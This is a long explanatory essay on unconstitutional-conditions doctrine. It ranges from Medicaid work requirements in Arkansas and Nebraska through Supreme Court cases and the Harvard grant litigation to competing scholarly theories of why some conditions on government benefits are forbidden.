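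If the survey answers were accurate, no more than about 3.9 per cent of low-income Arkansans in that age group could have been keeping Medicaid without meeting the work requirement. The surveys cannot show how many of that 3.9 per cent kept it.

Many people who qualified seem to have lost coverage because they did not know about the policy, misunderstood it or had trouble reporting. About a third of those in the target group with Medicaid or marketplace coverage had heard nothing about the policy. Of the people the state had told to report, only 49.3 per cent did so regularly. The most common reason for not reporting was that people thought they did not meet the requirement, yet all 22 respondents who gave that reason did meet it, judging by their other answers. Others had no internet access or found the process confusing. The online portal also closed at 9 p.m. each day, according to KFF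 Health News in *Study: Arkansas Medicaid Work Requirement Hits Those Already Employed*.

Alex Azar, then the federal health secretary, told a Senate committee that only 1,452 of the 18,000 had reapplied, and called this "a fairly strong indication" that the others had found jobs with insurance. Some people probably did find other coverage, since the uninsured rate rose by less than Medicaid coverage fell. But the surveys found no rise in employment and no significant rise in employer insurance. People who never knew why their coverage ended might also not reapply, so the low number of reapplications is as ambiguous as a low rate of appeals.

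Medicaid recipients have a right to a hearing, but one would not have helped most of those removed, because they had never filed a report and filing was itself a condition of coverage. Someone who worked 80 hours a month without reporting it had fulfilled the rule's purpose but still broken its terms. A hearing officer checking whether the report had arrived would have found that it had not. Barbara James had been in much the same position.

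The court order that restored people's coverage concerned the whole programme. The judge ruled that the federal government should not have approved the work requirement because it did not serve Medicaid's main objective, and an appeals court agreed. Individuals could benefit without proving that they had worked, or even knowing about the lawsuit.

The harm may have outlasted the loss of coverage. Among Arkansans aged 30 to 49 who had lost Medicaid or marketplace coverage in the previous year, half reported serious problems paying off medical debt, and 64 per cent had delayed taking medicine because of its cost. Both rates were significantly higher than among people who stayed covered. Sommers and colleagues could not tell who had lost coverage because of the work requirement, since some people leave Medicaid every year in every state.

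### Nebraska and the national requirement

In 2025 Congress added a work requirement to federal Medicaid law. It applies from 1 January 2027 in 44 states, counting Washington, D.C., according to KFF's *Tracking Implementation of the 2025 Reconciliation Law*. It mainly covers adults who qualify through the Affordable Care Act's Medicaid expansion, nearly 20 million people in 2025. Unless they are exempt, they must spend 80 hours a month on work or community service, study at least half-time, or earn above a set monthly income. Arkansas had asked for monthly reports. The new law requires states to check compliance at application and at renewal, which will come twice a year, and allows them to check more often.

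Nebraska started its Medicaid work requirement early, in May 2026 for new applicants and in July for people already enrolled. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) reports that at least 1,090 people had lost coverage or been refused it by September. Of those who lost it at renewal, 92 per cent had not supplied the information the state asked for. Another 4,434 applicants failed to enrol for "any other reason", a category the state had not explained.

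The centre's director, Joan Alker, a critic of work requirements, takes the 92 per cent as proof that people lost coverage through red tape and not because they weren't working. But a missing document means only that the state could not confirm someone's work, and the person may have been working, exempt or neither. Procedural removals were also common before the new rule. KFF's *A Closer Look at Nebraska* puts them at 53 per cent of the state's disenrolments in 2025, although the two percentages may not cover comparable groups.

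Nebraska's other figures are better evidence of what prevents wrongful removal. Of the 2,449 people who kept coverage by meeting the activity requirement, 97 per cent did so by earning at least $580 a month. States can often confirm these earnings from wage records they already hold, without asking for paperwork. This works less well for volunteers, carers and people paid in cash, whose activity may not appear in any state database.

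Supporters argue that the Medicaid work requirement will move people out of poverty and stop benefits going to people who do not deserve them. According to WNYC's *In Nebraska, Americans begin to lose Medicaid under Trump's work rules*, they expect it to save the federal government $325 billion over ten years. Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026) cites the Congressional Budget Office's estimate that the policy will leave 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034. Neither number distinguishes between removing eligible people and removing ineligible ones, which saves the government the same amount per person.

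The same 2025 law widened an existing work requirement in SNAP, the federal grocery programme, and the results there are an early warning. Participation fell 14 per cent between June 2025 and August 2026, faster than forecasters had expected, according to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026). In Arizona it fell by about half, which state officials blamed on their own difficulties in carrying out the new rules.

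On 13 November 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, allowed states to delay enforcement until the end of June 2027. States that delay must still start assessing in January whether people meet the requirement, but they will not remove anyone from Medicaid or refuse anyone coverage solely for failing it. CMS also urged states to check existing data before asking people for documents. States have until 11 December to decide whether to delay. By late November about a dozen had said they would, while Iowa, which planned to start on 1 December, said it would not. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want to reverse the changes altogether.

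States that delay enforcement could use the time to measure their mistakes. Each will have a list of people whom its system marked as non-compliant but who are still enrolled, and it could contact a sample to find out how many were working or exempt. This would measure how many people enforcement would have wrongly removed, which researchers could only infer from the Arkansas surveys. A state would have to check a separate sample of people its system approved to find those who passed without meeting the requirement.

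## Is the condition itself allowed?

Better data checks would help Medicaid recipients who work but fail to report it, though not someone who, like Barbara James, objects to the requirement itself and needs a court to strike it down.

Courts sometimes ask whether the condition itself is allowed. The government may refuse a benefit for many reasons, but it may not make the benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right. This rule is hard to apply because almost every condition limits something the holder could otherwise do. The Supreme Court developed the rule in cases about business, speech and religion, and then had to decide which conditions it permits.

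### A contract to haul fruit

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Frost & Frost Trucking Co. v. Railroad Commission of California* (1926) concerned a firm that hauled citrus fruit by truck under a single private contract. California's railroad commission ordered the firm to stop until it had a certificate to use the highways this way. According to the state's highest court, a haulier who wanted the certificate had to become a common carrier, a business that serves the general public at rates the commission controls. The state court accepted that California could not simply order a private haulier to become a common carrier. But the state could keep private hauliers off its highways, so the court reasoned that California could let them on under any conditions it chose.

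Justice George Sutherland, writing for a six-to-three majority, assumed that California could close its highways to the firm. But he held that the state could not make the firm serve the public, and could not use its control of the roads to get the same result. The firm had a choice only "between the rock and the whirlpool", because it had to give up its livelihood or accept a burden that might be intolerable. He added that if a state could make someone give up one constitutional right in return for a favour, it could make them give up all of their constitutional rights.

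He also thought the law did nothing to protect the highways and was meant mainly to shield existing common carriers from competition. Holmes, dissenting with Justice Louis Brandeis, replied that the commission had only told the firm to get a certificate, and that a state with serious traffic problems could license businesses that used its roads. He quoted an earlier statement that the power to exclude "generally includes the lesser power to condition". But he agreed that a condition could be unlawful if the state imposed it for an unlawful end. By 1926, even Holmes did not hold the absolute view that later judges drew from his sentence about the policeman.

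The right at issue in *Frost* lost most of its importance in the late 1930s, when the Supreme Court stopped reviewing economic regulation closely. But later justices used Sutherland's reasoning to protect speech and religion.

### An oath and a Sabbath

California exempted veterans from some property tax. In 1954 it added to the application form an oath that the applicant did not advocate overthrowing the government by force or supporting a foreign enemy in wartime. Lawrence Speiser and another World War II veteran crossed out the oath, and the tax assessors refused them the exemption for that reason alone.

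In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the assessors argued that a tax exemption was a "privilege" or "bounty", so refusing it could not infringe free speech. Justice Brennan answered that refusing it to people because of what they said would deter them just as a fine would. But he decided the case on a narrower ground. He assumed that California could refuse the exemption to people whose advocacy was a crime, and objected that the state made each veteran prove that his was not. Even a veteran who signed the oath might have to persuade a sceptical assessor. Someone in that position will avoid saying lawful things that might be mistaken for criminal advocacy. California therefore had to prove that a veteran's advocacy was criminal before it could withhold the exemption.

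The Court had previously upheld loyalty oaths for public employees and union officers. Brennan distinguished those cases because a disloyal official could misuse his post, and removing him would end the danger. Denying a veteran a tax exemption does not remove him from any post, so in Brennan's view the state could only be punishing him. Black, who agreed with the result, noted that by then even wrestlers and junk dealers were subject to loyalty oaths.

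Unlike California's oath, which was aimed directly at political speech, the condition in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sherbert v. Verner* (1963) had nothing to do with religion on its face. Adell Sherbert, a Seventh-day Adventist, worked five days a week in a South Carolina textile mill until 1959, when the mill added Saturdays. She refused to work on Saturday, her Sabbath, and the mill dismissed her. Three other mills had no suitable five-day work. The state then denied her unemployment pay, ruling that she had turned down suitable work without good cause.

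Brennan thought this put the same kind of burden on her religion as a fine for worshipping on Saturday. He wrote that it was "too late in the day" to argue that unemployment pay was only a privilege. South Carolina could still have won by showing a compelling interest that it could not protect in a less intrusive way. The state suggested that people might invent religious objections, but had no evidence that they did. Of at least 150 Adventists in the area, only Sherbert and one other had failed to find work that left Saturdays free. State law also protected textile workers who refused Sunday work on grounds of conscience.

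The U.S. Supreme Court split seven to two. Justice John Harlan, dissenting, pointed out that South Carolina refused unemployment pay to anyone unavailable for work for personal reasons, so it had not singled Sherbert out. He thought the majority was forcing the state to give religious claimants money that it denied to others in the same position.

The Court later moved toward Harlan's view. In *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), it let Oregon refuse unemployment pay to two men fired for taking peyote in a religious ceremony, because a general criminal law prohibited the drug. *Sherbert* still applies where officials decide case by case which excuses to accept, as South Carolina's officials did when they judged whether a claimant had "good cause".

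### A teacher without tenure

Robert Sindermann had taught in Texas state colleges for ten years, the last four at Odessa Junior College on one-year contracts. In the 1968–69 academic year he was president of a teachers' association and left his classes several times to testify before the state legislature. He also supported making Odessa a four-year college, which its regents opposed. In May 1969 the regents let his contract lapse without a hearing or an official explanation, though they issued a press release accusing him of insubordination.

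In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), Justice Stewart separated Sindermann's claim about speech from his claim to a hearing. Sindermann's lack of tenure was "immaterial" to the speech claim. Stewart wrote that the government can refuse a benefit for any number of reasons, but that "there are some reasons upon which the government may not rely", including a teacher's protected criticism of his superiors.

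Sindermann's claim to a hearing depended heavily on tenure. Odessa's faculty guide said the college had no tenure system but wished each teacher "to feel that he has permanent tenure" while his teaching was satisfactory, he cooperated with others and he was "happy in his work". Statewide guidelines also suggested some form of tenure after seven years. If Sindermann could prove that these amounted to a real understanding that he had tenure, the college would owe him a hearing, though not necessarily his job.

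The two holdings give a holder different kinds of security. A grantor can avoid hearings by promising less, but it cannot dismiss a teacher for protected speech, however it words the contract.

Sindermann still had to prove that the regents had retaliated against him, and the justices sent the case back for trial. The regents said they had acted because he went to legislative hearings after they refused him leave. In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), the Supreme Court set a test for cases in which an employer may have had both a forbidden reason and a legitimate one. The employee must show that his protected speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the decision. The employer can then defend itself by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway.

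### Penalty or refusal to subsidise

Even under these cases, a condition on speech or religion is generally safe if the government could order the same thing directly. In *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006), law schools challenged a law that withheld federal money from universities unless they gave military recruiters the same access as other employers. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law because Congress could have required that access without offering any money.

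When a condition requires something the government could not order directly, courts ask whether the government is penalising the holder for using a right or merely declining to pay for its use. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Regan v. Taxation with Representation of Washington* (1983), a non-profit organisation wanted both to lobby Congress on tax policy and to have a tax status that lets donors deduct their gifts. Congress had denied that status to organisations that devote a substantial part of their activity to lobbying.

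Rehnquist, writing for a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court, treated the deduction as a subsidy from other taxpayers. The organisation's right to lobby did not include a right to make them help pay for it. It could move its lobbying to a separate organisation that received no deductible gifts, and keep receiving such gifts for its other work. The Court even allowed Congress to subsidise lobbying by veterans' organisations but not by charities generally.

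*Regan* and *Speiser* both concerned tax relief that depended on speech. Speiser would have lost his exemption because of his political opinions, even though the exemption did not pay for them, whereas Taxation With Representation lost only a subsidy for its lobbying. Blackmun, in a separate opinion that Brennan and Marshall joined, thought the law was constitutional because a group could lobby through a second organisation. Without that option, a group that lobbied at all would have lost support for its other work too.

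The Supreme Court relied on the same idea in *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), a much more divisive case. Federal rules barred family planning projects funded by the Title X programme from counselling patients about abortion or referring them for one. If a patient asked about abortion, a doctor could answer that the project did not consider it an appropriate method of family planning. The Court upheld the rules by five votes to four. Rehnquist reasoned that the government had chosen to fund one activity and not another, and that clinics could still provide abortion counselling through a separate project with separate money.

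Blackmun replied in dissent that the government was controlling what doctors told patients who depended on public clinics, and favouring one side of a controversy. His objection is strongest for a patient who has no other doctor and may not realise that the government has limited her doctor's advice. Allowing the clinic to speak through a separate project protects the clinic's freedom of speech, but may not help her.

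The distinction also depends heavily on the baseline. South Carolina could have said it was only declining to pay Sherbert to rest on Saturdays, not penalising her religion. Brennan saw a penalty because his baseline was the unemployment pay she would otherwise have received. Legal scholars have offered several competing theories of what makes such a condition wrong.

### Inside or outside the programme

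*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) gave courts another way to approach the problem. Congress had provided billions of dollars to fight HIV and AIDS abroad. It prohibited groups from using the money to promote prostitution and required most of them to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The groups that sued accepted the spending restriction but objected to the required policy, partly because it could hinder their work with prostitutes to prevent HIV.

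The Supreme Court struck down the policy requirement by six votes to two. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished conditions that define what the government is paying for from conditions that use the money to control speech outside the programme. An organisation can keep federal money out of its other projects, but it cannot hold a belief only while it is spending that money, so the requirement affected everything it said. A separate affiliate would not solve this, because the organisation would have to either stay silent or openly contradict its own policy. In 2020 the Court held that the groups' foreign affiliates could not invoke the First Amendment.

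Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought the government could reasonably choose partners who shared its aims. Nobody would object, he wrote, if it excluded Hamas from distributing American food aid, however efficiently Hamas delivered welfare. His example supports screening for views that make an organisation unfit for the work. It is less persuasive as a reason to exclude a health group that takes no position on prostitution and follows every rule about spending.

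Roberts admitted that the line was not always clear. A legislature can describe its programme broadly and then claim that almost any condition falls within it. A court therefore has to look at what the money pays for, not only at the legislature's description.

### Connection and proportion for land permits

The Supreme Court uses a more exact test when a city asks for land in return for a building permit. The right at stake is the developer's right to compensation under the Takings Clause. A city may need a developer to offset the effects of a new building, but it could also use its power over permits to get land without paying for it.

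The Nollans wanted to replace a bungalow on the California coast with a larger house. The state's coastal commission would allow this only if the Nollans let the public walk across their beach, partly on the grounds that the house would block the view of the ocean from the road. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the Court held that a condition must have an "essential nexus", or close connection, to the harm that would justify refusing the permit. This condition failed the test because letting people walk along the beach would not help people on the road see the ocean.

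In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), the Court added a requirement of "rough proportionality". Florence Dolan wanted to nearly double the size of her store in Oregon and pave its car park. As a condition of the permit, the city demanded land beside a creek for a public greenway and a strip for a pedestrian and cycle path. Both demands were reasonably connected to her project, since paving increases flooding and a larger store attracts more traffic. But the city had not explained why the greenway had to be open to the public. It estimated that the store would generate about 435 extra trips a day, and said only that the path "could" offset some of them. The Court did not require an exact calculation, but the city had to make some individual finding about how much land the effects of Dolan's project justified demanding.

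Two later cases closed possible loopholes in these rules. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), a Florida agency refused a landowner a permit after he would not pay to improve public wetlands miles away. The Court held that the test covers refusals as well as permits granted on conditions, and demands for money as well as land. Four justices dissented on the money point because they feared lawsuits over ordinary permit fees. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), a Californian had to pay a $23,420 traffic fee before putting a manufactured home on his land. The fee came from a general schedule that the county's elected board had adopted. The Court unanimously held that legislation is not exempt from the test, but left open how closely a fee for a whole class of properties must match the effects of each property.

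This test is attractive because a grantor has to identify a problem and show, with evidence, that its demand addresses the problem without taking much more than needed. But the Court has not extended the test to public benefits generally, and Scalia gave a reason in *Nollan* for treating them differently from building permits. He wrote that building on your own land is not a government benefit.

### Pressure on the states

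The size of a benefit can also matter. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 per cent of certain highway money from states that did not set their drinking age at 21. South Dakota stood to lose less than half of 1 per cent of its budget, which the Court considered only mild encouragement.

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 put much more money at risk. It required states to extend Medicaid to most adults on low incomes, and a state that refused could lose all its federal Medicaid money, including what it already received for other groups. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), seven justices held that this threat compelled states rather than persuaded them. Roberts called it "a gun to the head", since a state could lose more than 10 per cent of its overall budget. After the ruling, the federal government could withhold only the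 new money from states that declined to expand Medicaid. States may therefore choose whether to cover most of the adults who now face Medicaid work requirements.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting on this point with Justice Sonia Sotomayor, argued that Congress could have repealed Medicaid and then enacted a larger programme in its place. This is the greater-includes-the-lesser argument again. It is logically neat, but a legislature that threatens existing funding can get agreement from states that would have refused the expansion as a separate offer.

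The ruling protects states because the Constitution treats them as governments with their own authority. It gives people no similar protection. Blackmun thought James had a free choice even though she stood to lose her only income.

### A monitoring condition that survived

New York used home visits to check whether families met the other terms of their aid. In *Wyman v. James*, Blackmun compared the state to a private charity, which would naturally want to know how people spent its money. James had offered to supply information in other ways, but Blackmun thought outside sources could not always confirm that a child lived in the home or reveal an urgent medical need. He also relied on the limits placed on the visits, including a ban on visits outside working hours.

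Blackmun did not require New York to prove that a less intrusive check would fail, although Brennan had required this of South Carolina in *Sherbert*. The wording of the amendments partly explains the difference. The Fourth Amendment forbids only "unreasonable" searches, a qualifier the First Amendment lacks, so a court can weigh the state's need when it decides whether the Fourth Amendment right applies at all.

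Marshall, dissenting with Brennan, asked whether the majority would allow compulsory visits to every American home to look for child abuse. Douglas asked whether the Court would have taken the same approach to a wealthy farmer whom the government paid not to grow crops. The majority could answer that the state was checking its own programme, and that families outside it had not asked for public money. That reply works better against Marshall's question than against Douglas's, because the farmer had also accepted public money.

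### The Harvard grants

In the most prominent current dispute, the federal government sent Harvard two lists of demands in April 2025 and made its federal funding conditional on meeting them. Harvard University's *Brief for Plaintiff-Appellee* describes demands that the government audit the range of views on campus and that Harvard reduce the power of faculty "more committed to activism than scholarship". Harvard also had to hire and admit enough people to change the balance of opinion. Its president, Alan Garber, refused, and within hours the government announced a freeze on $2.2 billion. In May federal agencies sent letters terminating research grants.

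The U.S. Department of Justice's *Appellants' Reply Brief* argues instead that most of the longer April letter concerned conduct, including racial preferences in admissions and hiring, discriminatory harassment and uneven enforcement of campus rules. The Supreme Court had ruled against Harvard's use of race in admissions in 2023, and Harvard's own task force had documented serious antisemitism.

In September 2025, federal trial judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Harvard for rejecting the demands. Casey and Thanawala (2026) report in *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts to Harvard* that she restored more than $2.6 billion in funding and found that the research had little connection to discrimination against Jews. She also wrote that Harvard had been "plagued by antisemitism" and should have dealt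 with it better.

The government appealed in December 2025, according to Georgetown Law's litigation tracker. Three judges of the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, heard the appeal on 5 October 2026. The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) reports that Michael Velchik, arguing for the government, told them "there's no First Amendment right to money". Holmes gave McAuliffe almost the same answer, but since *Perry* that answer has not been enough.

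Velchik mainly argued that Harvard had sued in the wrong court. He said Harvard's right to the money came from its grants, so the suit was a contract claim and belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which specializes in money claims against the government. In August 2025 the Supreme Court had separated challenges to agency policy documents, which trial courts may hear, from challenges to terminated grants. A year later, the First Circuit applied that distinction in another grants case and held that a trial judge could not order agencies to resume payments.

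Paul Clement, for Harvard, replied that the university wanted protection against future retaliation, not a refund, and that the claims court could not order that protection. The government has stopped disputing the trial court's power over the freeze and now contests only its power over the termination letters. Because of that remaining dispute, Harvard could be right about the First Amendment and still have to start again in another court to keep money the government has already paid under Burroughs's order.

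The parties also disagree about Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. Before an agency cuts off money for a violation, it must warn the recipient, seek voluntary compliance, hold a hearing, make findings and report to Congress. Harvard says the government did not follow these steps. The U.S. Department of Justice answers that Title VI is not the only way to act against discrimination, and that the grants' terms allowed agencies to end awards that no longer served agency priorities. If Title VI were the only way, it argues, institutions accused of discrimination would have more procedural protection than other grant holders. Judge Sandra Lynch was unconvinced at the hearing, telling Velchik that "there was no investigation."

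On the First Amendment, the government relies on *Mt. Healthy*. Harvard rejected the whole letter, including the demands about conduct, and the government says it would have cut the funding for that part of the refusal alone. Harvard points to the freeze within hours of its refusal and to President Trump's attack on its "ideological" views a few days later. This is strong evidence that Harvard's speech was one reason for the freeze, but it does not settle what the government would have done without that reason. The missing Title VI process also weakens the government's argument. If discrimination by itself was enough to justify the cuts, it is hard to see why no agency held a hearing or made findings about it.

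Under the test from *Alliance for Open Society*, an audit of professors' opinions looks well outside the scope of a medical research grant. Not every demand on Harvard fails for this reason, because a rule against discrimination can properly cover the whole university. If the government had asked only for changes that civil rights law already required, Harvard would have had a much weaker case.

The judges seemed sceptical of the government, and Law360's *1st Circ. Doubts Harvard Grant Fight Belongs In Claims Court* gives the same impression. By early December 2026 there was no news of a ruling. In a related case, another judge in August dismissed the government's suit accusing Harvard of deliberate indifference to antisemitism, and the government has appealed. Law360's *Judge Tosses DOJ's Harvard Admissions Data Suit For Now* reports that a judge threw out a suit for Harvard's admissions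 records because the government had skipped steps required before suing.

### A checklist for reviewing a condition

1. **What must the holder do, stop doing or allow?** Identify the constitutional right this affects. If there is none, the doctrine does not apply.
2. **Could the government order the same thing directly?** If so, it can usually ask for it as a condition. Equal access for military recruiters is an example.
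3. **What does a holder lose by refusing?** Losing a subsidy for the restricted activity is usually permissible. Losing an unrelated benefit looks like a penalty.
4. **Does the condition stay within the programme?** Check whether the holder can still speak or act freely with separate money. A required statement of belief fails this check, because a holder cannot confine a belief to one project.
5. **Does a permit depend on giving up land or money?** Look for evidence that the demand addresses a harm the project would cause, and that its size roughly matches that harm.
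6. **Is the holder a state?** Compare the money at risk with the state's budget, and check whether refusing a new programme would end funding for an old one.
7. **How does the grantor check compliance?** Consider notice, the limits on any inspection, and whether documents would do as well. If the condition concerns speech, find out who has to prove a breach.
8. **Is the stated reason the real one?** Compare the timing, what officials said and the procedures they followed. Then ask whether the grantor would have made the same decision if the holder had never used the right.

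## The argument over why some conditions are forbidden

A lawyer can work through that checklist without knowing why the Constitution should stop a government from attaching terms to a benefit it is free to refuse. Law & Liberty's *Extortionary Governance* points out that the Supreme Court has never explained this satisfactorily. Since the 1980s, several law professors have offered explanations, which lead to different results in hard cases.

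### The greater-includes-the-lesser argument

Holmes used this argument against William Davis, the preacher on Boston Common. Written out in full, it has four steps:

1. The government has no duty to provide the benefit, so it may refuse it to everyone.
2. The power to refuse it to everyone includes the power to refuse it to anyone who will not accept a given condition.
3. A person who dislikes the condition can turn the benefit down, and is then no worse off than if the government had never offered it.
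4. The condition therefore takes nothing from anyone and violates no right.

Most critics accept the first step and deny the second. Reich called the idea "essentially an exercise in logic", in which the whole power must include all its parts. But refusing a benefit to selected people is a different act from refusing it to everyone, not a part of it. A city's power to close its swimming pool doesn't include the power to open it to everyone except Catholics, because excluding Catholics requires the city to consider people's religion and closing the pool does not.

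Critics can't reject the second step altogether, since a city that pays for school meals may refuse to feed adults. They therefore have to say which terms the greater power covers, and they disagree with one another about that.

Another concern is practical. If a court strikes out a condition, the legislature may drop the benefit, leaving people who would gladly have accepted the terms with nothing. How serious this is depends on how often legislatures do this. California, for example, still gives some veterans a property tax exemption more than sixty years after Lawrence Speiser won his case against the loyalty oath.

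### A $500 benefit for people who keep quiet

The third step depends on the baseline. Suppose a state pays every adult $500 a year, except people who publicly criticise the governor. A woman criticises him and gets nothing. The state has penalised her $500 if the baseline is receiving the money like everyone else, but if the baseline is a world without the programme, she has lost nothing and the state has only offered her $500 to keep quiet.

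The table compares this programme with an ordinary fine. Each figure is the change from a world with neither.

| Scheme | She keeps quiet | She speaks | Cost of speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 fine for criticism | $0 | −$500 | $500 |
| $500 benefit, paid for with outside money | +$500 | $0 | $500 |
| $500 benefit, paid for by a $500 tax on every adult | $0 | −$500 | $500 |

Speaking costs her $500 in every case, so her incentive to keep quiet is the same. A defender of the third step can reply that a benefit funded with outside money never leaves her poorer. But taxes fund most public benefits, and if her tax equals the benefit, the scheme affects her exactly as the fine does. The scheme is much less like a fine for someone like Barbara James, whose welfare payments presumably came mostly from other people's taxes.

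The Constitution doesn't specify which baseline to use. It allows the state to pay nobody or everybody. In *Understanding Constitutional Rights in a World of Optional Baselines*, Alexander called situations in which nobody has a valid constitutional complaint "constitutionally optional baselines".

The Supreme Court faced the same choice in 1977 and 1980, when it let governments pay for poor women's childbirth costs but not their abortions. It reasoned that the government had only declined to fund a protected activity. Sullivan, in *Unconstitutional Conditions and the Distribution of Liberty* (1989), objected that the justices had assumed their baseline without arguing for it. The women were no worse off than they would have been with no funding, but they were worse off than if the government had funded all medical needs. The Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, but the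 same difficulty arises with any subsidy that covers one way of using a right and not another.

### Kreimer's three baselines

Kreimer (1984), in *Allocational Sanctions*, tried to separate threats from offers. A threat leaves a person who refuses it worse off than some baseline, and an offer does not. He proposed three baselines:

- **History.** What did the person have before? If the woman received $500 last year without conditions, the new rule takes something from her.
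- **Equality.** What do other people in her position receive? If her neighbours all get $500, she is paying a penalty.
- **Prediction.** What would the government have done if it could not impose the condition? If it would have paid everyone, she is losing $500 because of what she said. If it would have had no programme, the $500 is an offer.

The baselines can conflict. A condition on a new programme counts as an offer under the historical baseline but as a penalty under the equality baseline. Equality also depends on the choice of comparison group. Harlan compared Adell Sherbert with other people who were unavailable for work for personal reasons, while Brennan also compared her with Sunday worshippers.

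Later writers have been drawn to prediction because it requires no such choice. Elhauge (2016) argued in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* that a threat is coercive only if it is "contrived", meaning that the threatened action would not have happened if nobody could have made the threat. On this test, the state coerces the woman if it would otherwise have paid her along with everyone else. The test is hard to apply because a court would have to work out what a whole legislature would have done under a different constitutional rule, and legislators who wanted to keep the condition could insist that they would have cancelled the programme without it.

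Sullivan's more basic objection was that nobody can call a proposal a threat without first explaining why the person was entitled to something better. The Constitution permits most redistribution and requires almost none, so it doesn't establish any such entitlement. "In a world without baselines, coercion cannot be tracked," she wrote. She also thought coercion was too narrow a concern, because the First Amendment protects speakers from milder discouragement too. If a small fine for criticising the governor is unconstitutional, a court should be able to strike down the condition on a $500 benefit without finding that the benefit was irresistible.

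This is a good criticism of Kreimer's method as a complete theory. It is less damaging where the baselines agree, as they would if a state took an existing payment away from only its critics. By 1989, Kreimer was arguing in *Government Largesse and Constitutional Rights* that the "swamp" of cases on benefits and rights was narrower and easier to cross than it looked.

The law professor Mitchell Berman has tried to explain coercion through the government's purpose, without a baseline. He first published his account in 2001 and summarised it in *Coercion, Compulsion, and the ACA* (Berman, 2012). It starts from the principle that it is wrong to threaten what it would be wrong to do. If the state may not withhold $500 to punish criticism, it may not threaten to do so either, even though it never had to offer the money.

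The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) quotes Berman's more recent examples of such leverage. President Trump cancelled the security clearances of lawyers whose firms would not donate work to causes he favoured, and revoked the press credentials of journalists who kept using the name "Gulf of Mexico". He also threatened Maine's school funding because the state let some transgender athletes compete in girls' sports. The purpose is easy to see in the journalists' case but harder to establish in Maine's, because the administration says it is enforcing a law against sex discrimination in schools that take federal money.

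### The state as the only seller

Epstein (1988), in *Unconstitutional Conditions, State Power, and the Limits of Consent*, treats conditions as a bargaining problem. He generally favours letting people make any agreement they like, unless one side uses force or fraud. But the state is often the only supplier of what the other side needs, and he thinks this gives it a power that the ordinary rules on force and fraud do not control.

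Suppose that using the highways is worth $10,000 a year to the trucking firm in *Frost*, and that its truck costs the state $1,000 in wear and repairs. If several companies owned competing roads, the firm would pay a little over $1,000. Because the state owns all the roads, it can demand anything up to $10,000, and it can demand obedience instead of money. The firm will agree to become a common carrier as long as that leaves it some profit. Nobody has lied to the firm or used force, and it is better off than it would be without the road. Epstein argues that the state can use this power to take the gains from the public's roads and pass them to a favoured group, such as the existing common carriers.

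Judges have voiced the same worry. Levine, Nash and Schapiro, in *The Unconstitutional Conditions Vacuum in Criminal Procedure*, quote a 2005 federal appeals court opinion that called government "a monopoly provider of countless services" and warned of "lopsided deals". The case concerned a man who had to consent to drug tests and home searches to stay out of jail before trial.

But monopoly does not explain the case law very well. Robert Sindermann could have taught at a private college or in another state, and the Supreme Court still protected his speech. Prosecutors have a complete monopoly on leniency, yet the Court lets them use it to press defendants to plead guilty. In *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978), a Kentucky prosecutor offered to recommend a five-year sentence if Paul Hayes pleaded guilty to forging a cheque for $88.30, and said he would seek a mandatory life sentence if Hayes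 insisted on a trial. Hayes went to trial and got life. The Court upheld the sentence by five votes to four.

Abrams, another law professor, replied that Epstein had not shown how the doctrine corrects the market failures he described. According to *Dealing with the Devil*, Reason's review of Epstein's 1993 book on the subject, Epstein acknowledged that the doctrine often would not settle welfare and education cases, and regretted that the Court had abandoned the older economic liberties that restrained the state directly. The gap in welfare cases is serious because people who depend on welfare have the least power to refuse the conditions attached to it.

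### The balance of power

Sullivan doubted that any theory about the individual bargain could succeed. She rejected theories based on coercion, and also the idea that a condition is acceptable if it is relevant to the benefit. In *Nollan*, the Supreme Court said that California could have demanded a public viewing spot instead of the beach path, but Sullivan observed that the public would have occupied the owners' land either way. She also argued that legislatures routinely combine unrelated measures, often for good reasons.

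Sullivan also did not think that constitutional rights were simply things nobody may sell. Freedom of speech includes the freedom to keep quiet, and people often promise a private employer that they will. She thought the problem was selling a right to the government.

Her own theory concerns how conditions distribute power across society. She argued that the most important constitutional liberties do more than protect individuals. They also keep part of life outside the state's control, require the government to treat people evenhandedly however they use their rights, and prevent a lower caste whose members have fewer rights because they depend on public help.

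The $500 programme damages all three. It reduces criticism of the governor, whether people feel threatened or tempted. It favours his supporters over his opponents. It also works best on people who need $500, so it silences poor residents more than rich ones. Sullivan's example of caste was a welfare programme that required mothers to accept sterilisation after a third child.

The theory explains why a bribe can be as bad as a fine, which Kreimer's approach does not. It also makes the government's size relevant, because the more a government has displaced private schools, insurers or charities, the more it can change people's behaviour by attaching terms to what it provides.

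However, almost any subsidy shifts power somewhat. Free public schools draw children away from religious ones, and food aid for pregnant women may make some of them less likely to seek an abortion. Sullivan accepted that the food aid was permissible because the effect was incidental, but thought a small adoption tax credit meant to discourage abortion would be a harder case. Judges would therefore have to decide how large a shift is too large, and she gave them no standard for doing so. She also stressed that even after a court finds a burden on a right, the government may be able to justify it.

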